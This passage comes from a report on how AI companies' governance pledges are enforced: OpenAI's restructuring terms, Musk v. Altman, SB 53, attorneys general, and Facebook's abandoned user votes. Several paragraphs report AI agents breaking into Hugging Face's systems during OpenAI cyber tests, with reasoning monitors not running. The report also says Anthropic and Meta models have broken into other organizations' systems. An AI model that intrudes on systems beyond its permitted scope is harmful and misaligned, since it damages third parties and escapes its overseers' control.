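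Altman argued that the cap made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". Obsolete replied that the cap would only matter if OpenAI did extremely well, so investors had little reason to fight over it unless they now thought that could happen. The economist Luigi Zingales argued that a cap of 100 times the investment hardly limits fundraising. OpenAI's lawyers said many potential investors had turned the company down because of its structure. Investors did write restructuring into their terms, so OpenAI probably was under real pressure. But this also suggests the cap was worth a lot of money, and that the restructuring moved much of that value from the public to investors.

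### What OpenAI first proposed, and what it got

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that a new public benefit corporation would run the business, while the nonprofit did charitable work in areas such as health care and education. The nonprofit would have owned shares but had no more control than any other minority shareholder.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, had the power to challenge OpenAI's proposed restructuring in court. After talks with them, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. In October the two offices agreed not to object to the restructuring in return for about 20 commitments. The table draws on the comparison in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025).

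| | 2019–2025 | First proposal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's power over the business | Full control of management | None beyond its shares | Appoints directors and can block decisions on safety and security |
| What directors must put first | The mission | Nothing; at best they balance the mission with other interests | The mission on safety and security; a balance on everything else |
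| Nonprofit's right to govern AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Nonprofit's stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the cap | Roughly 9–19% | 26%, plus the warrant |
| Attorneys general's oversight | Everything the nonprofit controlled | Almost nothing in the business | The nonprofit's use of its powers, and the commitments |

### The California memorandum, clause by clause

The memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) has 28 numbered paragraphs. Delaware's Statement of No Objection is a separate document with similar terms.

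#### Appointing and removing directors

Under paragraph 2, the Foundation's board has "the sole power and authority" to appoint the company's directors. It also has the power to remove them, but without the word "sole", because the company's charter lets other shareholders remove directors too. They need a two-thirds vote and can't remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. Some early reports, including Obsolete's, wrongly gave the Foundation the sole power to remove directors.

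The shareholders' power to remove a director would be hard to use. OpenAI's *Our structure* put the stakes at closing at 26% for the Foundation, roughly 27% for Microsoft and 47% for employees and other investors. If every share carries one vote and the Foundation opposes a removal, the other shareholders need about 67 of the remaining 74 percentage points, which they can't reach without Microsoft. Even if they succeed, the Foundation appoints the replacement. But the power still gives a director some reason not to annoy investors, and it would get easier to use if new share issues reduced the Foundation's stake.

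The memorandum has no term on dismissing the chief executive, and OpenAI made dismissal harder during the restructuring. New bylaws require the agreement of two thirds of the company's directors who aren't employees, according to the Shopifreaks newsletter *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), which drew on David Schizer's analysis for the Musk trial. Previously, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough. If the company's board consists of Altman and the eight other people who sit on both boards, six of those eight must vote to dismiss him, and any three can block the dismissal. The Foundation could avoid this requirement by first replacing the company's directors. That takes a majority of its own board, or six of 11, but is slower and much more public than a vote to dismiss.

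#### Decisions on safety and security

Under Paragraph 8, OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission on safety and security issues and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders". This replaces their usual duty to balance competing interests. The rule is in an article of the company's charter that the company can't amend without the Foundation's written approval.

This is probably the most valuable thing the attorneys general secured, but it has two gaps. It doesn't clearly cover decisions such as lobbying against a safety law, as Not For Private Gain points out. The mission also leaves room for commercial reasoning. OpenAI's lawyers argued in their letter that the company can't make sure AGI benefits everyone if it can't compete with better-funded rivals. A director who believes this could vote to release a risky model to keep up with Google, and truthfully say they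 hadn't considered shareholders' financial interests.

#### The power to halt a release

The Safety and Security Committee is part of the Foundation, not the company. Under paragraph 11, it can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when a model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds.

The committee's chair can't be a director of the company, but may attend all its board meetings and gets everything its directors get. The other members can sit on both boards, so they could outvote the chair.

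The details of the committee's powers are in documents that OpenAI had not published when the restructuring closed. One is a resolution that the nonprofit's board passed in September 2024. Another is a contract between the Foundation and the company, which OpenAI must send to the attorney general along with any material amendment. Outsiders can therefore read that the committee can halt a release, but not how it would do so.

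*OpenAI Report Card* states that the memorandum requires the Foundation to staff the committee properly, but the memorandum contains no such term. Paragraph 13 could be just as useful, because it requires the company to give the Foundation the employees, research and models it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The Foundation can therefore get staff for the committee whenever it wants, but nobody can force it to request them.

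#### Notice to the attorney general

Under paragraph 19, the Foundation must give California 21 days' written notice before it consents to certain changes, including a change of control of the company, a change to its mission, or a charter amendment that would remove the Foundation's right to appoint directors.

If the attorney general objects after receiving notice and OpenAI goes ahead anyway, the attorney general has to persuade a judge to stop it. Twenty-one days is not long to prepare a case about the ownership of one of the world's most valuable companies, but the period doesn't start until OpenAI has supplied all the material facts, and the attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense. A material change to the committee's authority also requires advance notice, but the memorandum doesn't specify how much.

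#### Giving up the Class N shares

The Foundation's control comes from its Class N shares, and paragraphs 2 and 7 protect that control only while it holds them. The decision to give them up, "if ever, is in the control of the NFP Board" (the nonprofit's board). If a simple majority is enough, six of its 11 directors could give up the shares.

Directors might have a respectable reason to sell control. Obsolete cites an estimate by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz that control alone should be worth 20–40% of the company. At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion at the time of the 2026 trial, that is $170 billion to $341 billion. That much money could fund medical research on an enormous scale, and a director might conclude in good faith that it would benefit humanity more than keeping control would.

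The directors would still owe a legal duty to the mission. A surrender would almost certainly count as a change of control, so California would get its 21 days' notice. But no shareholder or member of the public would have to agree.

#### Ending the agreement

Under paragraph 27, the memorandum "can only be terminated upon written consent of both Parties". It has no expiry date. OpenAI can't end it alone, which makes it far stronger than anything in the company's blog posts or policies. However, a future California attorney general could agree to release OpenAI, and the office is elected and changes hands. Voters could punish that decision afterwards but couldn't block it. Delaware's terms would remain, because California has no power over them.

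The memorandum also bears on the stop-and-assist promise in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which Altman left out of his new principles in April 2026. Under paragraph 4, the company must publish the Charter as the principles it will use to carry out its mission, and a blog post can't cancel that requirement. Not For Private Gain argues, however, that the promise would be legally binding only if it were in the company's certificate of incorporation, and it isn't. It is therefore doubtful that anyone could force OpenAI to keep the promise.

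### Who decides on an ordinary release

In most cases OpenAI's management decides when to release a model. Under the April 2025 Preparedness Framework, an internal group, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews a model's risks and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he chooses, decides whether to go ahead and which remaining risks to accept. The Safety and Security Committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

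TechCrunch, in a September 2026 report relayed by the Ukrainian site InternetUA, described the committee as having the final say on whether OpenAI releases new models. It does in the sense that it can overrule management, but its power also depends on what happens when it does nothing. Suppose management approves ten models in a year and a part-time committee has time to study four. The other six would be released unexamined if the committee only has a veto, but would have to wait if each release needs its approval.

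The memorandum is ambiguous about whether models must wait for the committee's approval. Paragraph 9 promises the committee "an effective approval right", which suggests that they must. But it also says this right must be "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring, and the framework then in force left the decision with management. The contract between the Foundation and the company may settle the question, which is a good reason for OpenAI to publish it.

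*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter from three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 (Korbak, Wang and Balesni), is addressed to the committee, the Safety Advisory Group and a Mission Advisory Council as the bodies responsible for overseeing safety. Under the memorandum's terms, management can't simply withdraw the committee's powers, but the other two bodies have no such protection.

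### The same people on two boards

Not For Private Gain argues that if the directors who sit on both boards come to feel loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's power to hire and fire them is "effectively meaningless", because they would be supervising themselves. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

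The overlap weakens any term that needs both boards to agree. Suppose two boards each had a 30% chance of agreeing to narrow the committee's powers. If they decided independently, both would agree only 9% of the time. If the same people make up most of both boards, the chance is close to 30%, about the same as if only one board had to agree.

OpenAI says its Foundation and company share directors "to avoid fragmented governance", and the point has some merit. Two boards with different members could deadlock over every large decision. Directors who sit on the company's board also see its plans and accounts firsthand, which the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 often did not. But the chair of the Safety and Security Committee gets the same information as an observer, without a vote or a duty to shareholders, and OpenAI could have given every Foundation director that role.

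The memorandum does little to reduce the overlap. It required a second Foundation-only director, besides the committee's chair, within a year, and OpenAI met the deadline by appointing Paul Christiano. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that OpenAI and the rest of the AI industry were not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. A director willing to say that publicly on his first day is a valuable addition, but two votes out of 11 can't block a board decision.

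Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties, which the company's own chief compliance officer helps provide. A majority of the company's directors must be independent, but the company's board decides who qualifies. Obsolete judged in 2025 that four of the board's eight members plausibly would not qualify as independent, because they worked for OpenAI or their businesses had dealings with it.

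Defenders of the deal can fairly answer that it is much better than the first proposal. Not For Private Gain, which had campaigned against the restructuring, called the result "a substantial improvement". Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee, told Obsolete that it was better than he had expected. He thought the overlap mattered less because Foundation directors owe the mission a legal duty that the attorneys general can enforce. The December 2024 plan would have imposed no such duty over the business and created no committee able to stop a release.

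But OpenAI's first proposal is a lenient standard for judging the result, because a company that opens with an extreme offer will look reasonable when it retreats. Compared with what OpenAI promised in 2019, the public lost the profit cap, the nonprofit's control of management and the nonprofit's right to govern AGI. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* found the result largely consistent with the status quo, which is true of who appoints the directors but not of the financial terms.

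Control rights can also protect the people who hold them. In February 2025, when Elon Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was considering giving the nonprofit special voting rights to fend off a hostile bid. Not For Private Gain cites that report and warns that if the Foundation's directors side with the company, the Foundation's powers will mainly shield them from large shareholders such as Microsoft. The Class N shares would then protect OpenAI's leaders in roughly the way Class F shares protect Anthropic's founders.

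OpenAI's restructuring reduced the public's claim on the company from what it was in 2019, but gave two state attorneys general specific terms to enforce. No similar agreement with a state protects Anthropic's commitments, which rest mainly on its charter and its trust. Anthropic was never a charity, so no attorney general had the chance to negotiate over its structure.

### xAI and DeepMind

Musk's company xAI registered in Nevada in 2023 as a public benefit corporation. CNBC, citing state records, reported in August 2025 that xAI had given up that status by May 2024, when Musk was suing OpenAI for allegedly abandoning its mission. Nevada law let xAI make the change with its shareholders' approval and without any outside body's consent.

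Outsiders were slow to notice that xAI had dropped its public benefit status. A year later, OpenAI's lawyers still described it to California's attorney general as "a Nevada-incorporated PBC", although they were attacking Musk in the same letter and had good reason to check. The loss may have been small, since public benefit status leaves so much to the directors. But a promise gives the public very little protection if a company can drop it and its main rival doesn't find out for a year.

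DeepMind's founders were much more ambitious. When they sold the London laboratory to Google in 2014, they obtained a promise of an ethics board. *1843* magazine reported in 2019 that an agreement from the time of the sale gave this board control of any AGI that DeepMind built. Neither company published the agreement or named the board's members. The founders then spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure, arguing that no single company should control such powerful technology. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks. Two years later, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory.

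DeepMind's founders had the most bargaining power before the sale, when Google still needed their signatures. Afterwards they were asking Google to give away something it had already paid for, and could offer only to stay in return. Even the ethics agreement was weak if it worked as *1843* described, because it was a contract between Google and its own subsidiary, and Google could replace the DeepMind managers who might have enforced it.

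OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee depends on the same kind of contract, between a foundation and a company that share most of their directors. If those directors wanted to weaken the committee, they could change the contract by signing for both sides, though unlike Google, they would have to tell an attorney general first.

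## Who can act when a pledge is broken

A binding promise, as DeepMind's ethics agreement may have been, has little value unless someone has the legal right to enforce it and a reason to do so.

Members of the public usually have no right to sue over a broken pledge. A federal court will hear a case only from someone who has personally been injured, and a worry that everybody shares, such as who controls advanced AI, doesn't count. State law is looser but often leads to the same result. In California, a private person can sue a business for unfair or deceptive conduct only after losing money or property because of it, and can sue over a public nuisance only if it harmed them in some special way. Hugging Face suffered an injury it could sue over when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, but someone who merely believed Altman's statement that no one should have the ring did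 not.

Enforcement therefore falls to a small number of officials and insiders.

| Who can act | Legal basis | What they need first | What they can win | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State attorney general | Supervision of charities | Evidence of a breach | Court orders that protect charitable assets | Nobody can make the office act |
| Shareholders | Directors' duty to balance profit and public benefit | 2% of the shares, or $2 million of listed stock if that is less | Orders or damages | Courts defer to informed directors with no personal stake |
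| Donors | Charitable trust | A gift made for a specific purpose | Orders or the return of assets to the charity | Short time limits |
| Investors | Securities fraud | A loss on shares they bought or sold | Damages | Vague promises aren't statements of fact |
| Consumer protection agencies | Bans on deceptive business practices | A misleading claim that matters to customers | Orders, and sometimes penalties | Few customers choose a product for its governance |
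| California's attorney general, under SB 53 | The company's own safety framework | A breach of the framework or the law | Up to $1 million per violation | The company writes the framework |
| Employees | Whistleblower protection | Reasonable grounds for a report | Protection from retaliation | They can report a breach but not stop it |

### Attorneys general and charitable assets

California's attorney general has primary responsibility for protecting charitable assets in the state, including those of nonprofits incorporated elsewhere, such as the OpenAI Foundation. The office can sue without owning shares or showing that it was injured. It has ten years to sue over a charitable trust, much longer than a donor gets.

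The October 2025 memorandum between OpenAI and the California Attorney General added a second route by letting either side take a dispute over its terms to the Superior Court in San Francisco. But the terms apply only to those two parties, so a campaign group that discovers a breach can only ask the attorney general to act. The memorandum also sets no penalty, so the state would have to persuade a judge to impose one or to order OpenAI to comply.

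The state agreed not to object to OpenAI's restructuring on the condition that OpenAI had left out no material facts. If OpenAI did leave some out, the attorney general could argue that the agreement no longer held and ask a judge to undo the restructuring. That would be a severe penalty, but few officials would want to seek it now that investors have put billions of dollars into the new company.

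California law lets the attorney general authorise a private person to bring a charity case in the office's place, which is about as close as a member of the public can get to bringing one independently. This doesn't help much if the attorney general is the obstacle, because the attorney general also decides who gets permission.

None of these powers reaches Anthropic, Meta, SpaceX or Google DeepMind, because no charity controls them.

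### Shareholders and investors

Under Section 367 of Delaware's corporation law, stockholders must own a minimum stake to sue over how a public benefit corporation's directors balance their duties. Because Anthropic is now listed, the minimum is $2 million of stock. At the November offer price of $83, that is 24,097 shares, or a little over 0.0001% of the company. About 241 people with 100 shares each could meet it together. Without the dollar threshold, they would need 2% of the $1.5 trillion company, or $30 billion of stock.

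OpenAI is not listed on a stock exchange, so shareholders need to hold 2% of its shares between them to sue, a stake worth about $17 billion at its $852 billion valuation. Microsoft and the Foundation could each qualify alone, but hardly anyone else could. A listing would lower the threshold to $2 million in shares, which would probably be the largest gain in outside accountability from going public.

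A campaign group could raise $2 million, but winning in court would be much harder. After the MPower ruling in July 2026, a court is unlikely to second-guess directors who informed themselves and had nothing personal to gain. The duty requires directors to balance interests, so a shareholder could also use the same section to complain that Anthropic had sacrificed too much profit for safety. A founder's pledge in an essay or interview isn't part of the directors' duty, although a judge might treat it as evidence of what the company thought its mission required.

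Investors who bought or sold shares can also sue under federal law over a false statement of fact that mattered to the price. They normally have to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Investors who bought shares under a prospectus don't have to prove this.

Vague promises escape liability because courts assume that no sensible investor relies on general optimism. Altman's remark that "the right approach is for people to deeply control the future" is an opinion, and nobody could prove it false. The law also protects many forecasts by listed companies if they come with proper warnings, though not forecasts made in an initial public offering. By contrast, Amodei's announcement that Anthropic had put off a training run by at least six weeks would be a false statement of fact if the run had already started.

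Even then, investors can recover only what they lost. If breaking an expensive promise to the public raises the share price, shareholders have no loss to sue over. Securities law therefore works best for promises that investors wanted the company to keep.

### Donors, and the case of *Musk v. Altman*

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI is the most serious attempt so far to enforce an AI company's founding promises in court. He gave the nonprofit about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, including $5 million a quarter at first and later the rent on its offices. He sued in August 2024, arguing that he gave the money on the condition that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit and make its technology open source.

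Musk asked the court to pause the restructuring during the case. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused in March 2025 because it was "a toss-up" whether his donations had created a charitable trust, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. She indicated that she would lean towards blocking the restructuring if they had, but Musk would otherwise have no standing, Fortune (2025) reported. She saw enough public interest in the question to offer an early trial on it.

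#### What the judge allowed to proceed

OpenAI then tried to end the case without a trial. It first argued that a donor can't enforce a charitable trust. Until 1964 only California's attorney general could, but that year the state's Supreme Court let trustees sue as well, partly because it was impractical to leave all enforcement to one office. The court was more worried about "harassing litigation" from the general public. In 2005 another court allowed a donor to sue over a medical professorship at the University of California, Los Angeles, which had taken the money without hiring a qualified person. Gonzalez Rogers followed these cases in January 2026 and held that Musk had standing. FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* reproduces her reasoning.

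OpenAI also argued that Musk had lost any legal interest in the money by giving it through intermediaries, mostly funds that let a donor take a tax deduction at once and recommend a charity later. The judge rejected this too, because accepting it would have made a large number of charitable gifts unenforceable. OpenAI's third argument was that Musk had given the money for its general purposes, with no conditions. The evidence on this conflicted, so she left that question for trial.

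The order also helps show when a broken promise counts as fraud. Under California law, a promise can be fraudulent if the person making it doesn't intend to keep it, but not merely because they later change their mind. Outsiders can rarely prove what the person intended. Musk had unusually good evidence, because OpenAI had to hand over the private notes of its co-founder Greg Brockman. In late 2017, while Altman and Brockman were telling Musk that they wanted to keep the nonprofit, Brockman wrote that he couldn't say they were committed to it: "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". (A b-corp is a for-profit company with a social purpose.) The judge thought that somebody could read the notes as showing an intent to deceive, but she didn't find that they did.

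Musk's claims for fraud, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment survived, as did a claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI's leaders breach their duties. But Fortune (2026) reported that the case against OpenAI had narrowed to breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment by the time the trial opened. No jury decided whether the 2017 assurances were fraudulent.

#### The trial and the exact ground of the verdict

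The trial began in Oakland on 27 April 2026 before nine jurors, whose verdict would only advise the judge. On 18 May they decided unanimously, in less than two hours, that Musk had sued too late, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026). Schrager reported in the legal newspaper *Daily Journal* that news of the verdict interrupted Musk's damages expert, who had spent an hour testifying that $134 billion of OpenAI's value came from Musk's donations. Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict and immediately dismissed the claims.

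The time limit was three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. The charitable trust claim was too late if Musk knew, or should have known, about the alleged breach before August 2021. He claimed that he realised what had happened only in late 2022, around the time of Microsoft's $10 billion investment. OpenAI had considerable evidence against this. Musk had testified that he began to suspect in 2017 that he "was being swindled". Altman sent him the proposed terms of the for-profit arm in August 2018, and in 2020 Musk wrote publicly that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI.

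| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Can a donor sue to enforce a charitable trust? | Yes, the judge held in January 2026 |
| Does giving through an intermediary end that right? | No, on the facts of Musk's gifts |
| Did Musk's donations create a trust? | Nobody decided |
| Did OpenAI break its founding promises? | Nobody decided |
| Did Microsoft help it do so? | Nobody decided; the judge dismissed the claim along with the others |
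| Did Musk sue in time? | No |

The jury never considered whether OpenAI had kept its promises, so the case doesn't show that it did, or that it would have lost without a technicality. The Decoder (2026) reported that Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

Musk's appeal looks unlikely to succeed. The date he sued is undisputed, but when he should have known of a breach is a question of fact, and appeal courts are reluctant to reopen such questions. The judge hinted as much after the verdict, according to Fortune (2026). The unusual use of an advisory jury adds some uncertainty because its verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court, according to a law professor quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026). If Musk won the appeal, he would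 probably get another trial rather than a ruling that OpenAI had broken its promise.

#### The problem with gradual change

The case exposes a weakness in any promise that only a donor can enforce. A founder who changes the company slowly enough, and tells people a little at each stage, may never give the donor a good time to sue. OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019, moved nearly all its staff and intellectual property there, took $13 billion from Microsoft over several years, and restructured in 2025. If Musk had sued in 2019, OpenAI could have replied that the nonprofit still controlled everything and that profits were capped. By the time the change was obvious, the jury found, he was too late.

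Time limits on lawsuits protect employees and investors, who make plans around a company's structure. It would be unfair to let a donor wait a decade to see whether the company became valuable before objecting. But the public, which never had the right to sue, lost its most active private enforcer because that person waited too long.

Musk was an odd person to represent the public. In 2017 he had proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla, and by the time he sued he was running a competitor. The judge called the trial "a gigantic irony" for that reason. She also excluded most argument about AI safety, because the case was about a charity's assets. A donor can drop a claim, settle it privately or pursue it to hurt a rival, and no one can make the donor put the public first.

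The lawsuit did some public good even though it failed. It made public Brockman's notes, the list of Altman's outside investments, and testimony that the Safety and Security Committee had twice asked to delay a model. OpenAI had published none of these, and other enforcers can now use them.

### Consumer protection and SB 53

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general can act against companies that deceive consumers. They don't have to wait for a customer to lose money. They ask whether a claim would mislead a reasonable customer about something that mattered to their choice. "We test every model for dangerous abilities before release" might meet that test if false. A statement that the public should govern AI probably wouldn't, since few people choose a chatbot based on the company's board structure. Only the FTC can enforce its statute. It can order a company to stop,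 but it often can't impose a fine until the company breaks that order.

SB 53 comes closer to enforcing a company's own words. It requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks and bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they have done so. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which the law, as passed in 2025, caps at $1 million per violation. Suppose a company would gain $100 million by skipping tests its framework requires and releasing a model a month early. Even if the state were certain to catch it, the fines would not cancel out the gain unless the state proved at least 100 violations. Bad publicity, however, might well cost the company more than the fines.

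The law may also encourage companies to promise less. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and European rules, alongside its existing Preparedness Framework. Not For Private Gain (2026) found the new framework weaker. Under the older one, OpenAI would stop developing a model that reached a critical level of capability, and would work with outsiders on testing. The new one has no commitment to stop, and says only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" from outsiders. It also applies mainly to models that OpenAI deploys externally, although the Hugging Face attack began during internal tests.

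Breaking the new framework can bring penalties under SB 53, but OpenAI's more demanding promises are now in a separate document that is harder to enforce. Companies have an obvious incentive to do this, which the legislature could remove by specifying in more detail what the framework must contain at minimum. To its credit, OpenAI asked California's governor after the attack to strengthen SB 53 with shutdown controls and independent audits, according to *OpenAI Report Card*.

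### Employees

Most of these enforcers need somebody inside the company to tell them what happened. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks. They can report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, to the attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to report internally. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue and recover legal fees. The protection doesn't cover every engineer who sees a problem, or someone who goes straight to a journalist.

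Other laws cover more people. California protects employees in general who report suspected lawbreaking to the government. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of what it collects if the penalties exceed $1 million. This gives an employee with valuable stock a financial reason to speak.

But these whistleblower laws protect only reports of danger or lawbreaking. An employee who learned that OpenAI had quietly abandoned Altman's plan for an elected board would have nothing illegal to report, because no law required the company to hold an election. A vague pledge therefore makes it harder for both whistleblowers and courts to act.

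### Official action in late 2026

California has gone furthest. By early September, Attorney General Rob Bonta had opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack. He told an industry conference that month that his team was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026). At the end of the month he served OpenAI with a subpoena (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

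California's attorney general sued OpenAI in mid-November. He alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Department of Justice, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The state blames the lack of safeguards for the attack (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). It also calls OpenAI a public nuisance and its safety claims deceptive (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026).

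The word "knowingly" will matter. Not For Private Gain collected OpenAI's own disclosures about the attack, and some help the state. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". The company restarted cyber tests on 7 July, after agents had crashed an internal server. Its systems for monitoring the models' reasoning weren't running on the tests involved. OpenAI can answer that staff didn't understand what they were seeing, which would make the company careless but not necessarily dishonest.

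Claims of deception and public nuisance don't depend on OpenAI having started as a charity. If a court accepts these claims, a state could bring them against Anthropic, Meta or any other developer after a similar incident. Anthropic's and Meta's models have also broken into other organizations' systems, though Not For Private Gain judged OpenAI's case arguably the most serious.

The FTC is at an earlier stage. On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, similar to subpoenas, for documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards. *OpenAI Report Card* describes the demands as part of a wider investigation into whether leading AI companies put consumers at risk. A demand for documents isn't an accusation, and many such investigations end without a case.

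The House Oversight Committee opened an inquiry in May into Altman's outside investments. A committee can demand documents and embarrass a witness, but it can't fine a company or order it to keep a promise. Congress would have to pass a law to do that. The ten state attorneys general who wrote to the SEC about Altman's investments were asking another agency to act.

### Are elected officials the right people to enforce a pledge?

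The case for relying on attorneys general is strong. Voters choose California's attorney general and can remove him, which makes him a more natural agent for the public than Elon Musk. His office can compel a company to produce evidence, and it doesn't compete with OpenAI or own its stock. If anyone could sue, rivals could easily harass a company, and many plaintiffs could each ask a judge for something different.

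Yet officials bargain, and they may seek terms that differ from what the public was promised. The restructuring memorandum opens with praise for OpenAI's jobs and its contribution of more than a billion dollars a year to California's economy, and its first numbered term keeps both headquarters in the state. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before agreeing to move a headquarters out of California, the same notice it must give before agreeing to a change of control. OpenAI's mission is to benefit all of humanity, but only Californians elect the attorney general who negotiated those terms, and only voters in Delaware, a state of about a million people, elect the other attorney general involved. People in other countries have no official representing them in the matter.

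Bonta sued OpenAI in November, 13 months after signing the 2025 agreement, which is good evidence against the most cynical view, that the agreement had made him an ally of the company. But he sued after an attack that made headlines around the world, when doing nothing would have been politically awkward. A slower failure, such as a safety committee with no staff of its own, gives an official much less reason to act. Political pressure can also lead an official to bring a weak case against an unpopular company.

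As officials have described them, the actions begun in 2026 concern safety, privacy and conflicts of interest, where there are identifiable victims or money involved. None is about a broken promise to share power. Officials therefore seem much more likely to enforce a pledge about testing models than an equally clear one about who makes decisions.

Having several enforcers with different motives helps. Suppose an attorney general, a group of shareholders and a federal agency each have a one-in-three chance of stopping a particular breach. If their chances are independent, there is about a 70% chance that at least one of them will stop it. That is just enough to deter the founder in the earlier example, where the chance had to be more than two thirds. But the chances often aren't independent, because all three may rely on the same employee coming forward. Having more enforcers also doesn't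 help with a pledge like Altman's elected board, which none of the three has a legal basis to enforce.

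## Giving the public itself a vote

Attorneys general can act for the public only when a company may have broken the law, and keeping control is rarely illegal for a founder. A company can also let outsiders make some decisions themselves, and several companies have tried this. How much power each one gave away depended on who chose the question, who could take part, whether the company had to follow the result, and who could end the process.

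### Facebook's elections

In February 2009 Facebook changed its terms of use without notice, and users protested that it was claiming permanent rights over whatever they posted. Facebook restored the old terms and about a week later promised users a vote on its policies. "Companies like ours need to develop new models of governance," Mark Zuckerberg said in the announcement (Facebook, 2009).

If more than 7,000 users commented on a proposed change to its terms of use, Facebook would hold a vote. The result would be binding if more than 30% of active users took part, and advisory otherwise. Computerworld's *In nod to users, Facebook opens vote on terms of service* quoted Zuckerberg's promise that the 30% rule would cover "this vote and any future one". Users could not vote on product decisions, such as which features the site launched.

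Before anyone had voted, the Cambridge computer scientists Bonneau, Preibusch and colleagues (2009) called the plan "democracy theatre" in *Comments on Facebook’s Proposed Governance Scheme*. They pointed out that Facebook would write the options on the ballot, decide who counted as an "active" user, and choose how prominently to advertise the vote. They also thought the 30% threshold was probably unrealistic.

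In the first vote, in April 2009, users chose between Facebook's old terms and new ones. Facebook had about 200 million users, so a binding result needed 60 million votes, and it got about 640,000. The Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009) estimated that just working out how the documents differed took an hour. About three quarters of the voters preferred the new terms, as Facebook did, and the company announced that it would ignore the threshold and treat the result as valid. The Associated Press (2009) reported that Facebook would consider a lower threshold for future votes.

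Facebook never lowered it. Elliot Schrage, who ran the company's communications and public policy, opened a second vote in June 2012. In *The Facebook Site Governance Vote* (2012), he acknowledged that the process had not changed since 2009, although the site had grown to more than 900 million users. Opponents of new privacy terms had forced this vote by leaving far more than 7,000 comments. *Facebook Users Force Vote on Privacy Changes* (EPIC, 2012) reports that one campaign group generated 30,000 on the German version alone. The voters rejected the new terms by a wide margin, but Facebook adopted them anyway (Benton Institute, *Results of the Facebook Site Governance Vote*).

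That November, Facebook proposed to abolish voting. *Proposed Updates to our Governing Documents* (Schrage, 2012) argued that the 7,000-comment trigger rewarded the quantity of comments over their quality. Users voted on this proposal in Facebook's third vote, and *Our Site Governance Vote* (Schrage, 2012) reported the result.

| Vote | Users | Votes needed | Votes cast | Turnout | Result | Facebook's response |
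|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | about 200 million | 60 million | about 640,000 | 0.32% | about 75% for the new terms | Waived the threshold and adopted them |
| June 2012 | over 900 million | 270 million | 342,632 | 0.04% | 87% for the old terms | Adopted the new terms |
| December 2012 | over 1 billion | 300 million | 668,872 | 0.07% | 88% for the old terms | Adopted the new terms and ended voting |

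The arithmetic of the last vote is short:

0.30 × 1,000,000,000 = 300,000,000 votes needed

300,000,000 ÷ 668,872 ≈ 450

Facebook would have needed about 450 times as many voters. The votes in all three elections total about 1.65 million, or 0.55% of the number required.

Facebook's number of users rose fivefold, which made a vote much easier to force but much harder to win. The trigger stayed at 7,000 comments, while the threshold of 30% of users rose from 60 million people to 300 million. Facebook could have raised the trigger and lowered the threshold, but it scrapped the vote instead. Zuckerberg controlled the company, so he needed nobody else's consent.

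Facebook had a fair argument that the voters were unrepresentative. With only 40% of all users opposed to the December changes, opponents would still have won 88% of the vote if they were 11 times as likely as supporters to take part. A gap that large is quite possible when fewer than one user in a thousand votes. Schrage also argued that regulators in the United States and Ireland now held the company to account. But regulators enforce the law, and users may dislike a legal change. Facebook's case is also harder to accept because it waived the threshold the one time the voters agreed with it.

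### Elon Musk asks whether to step down

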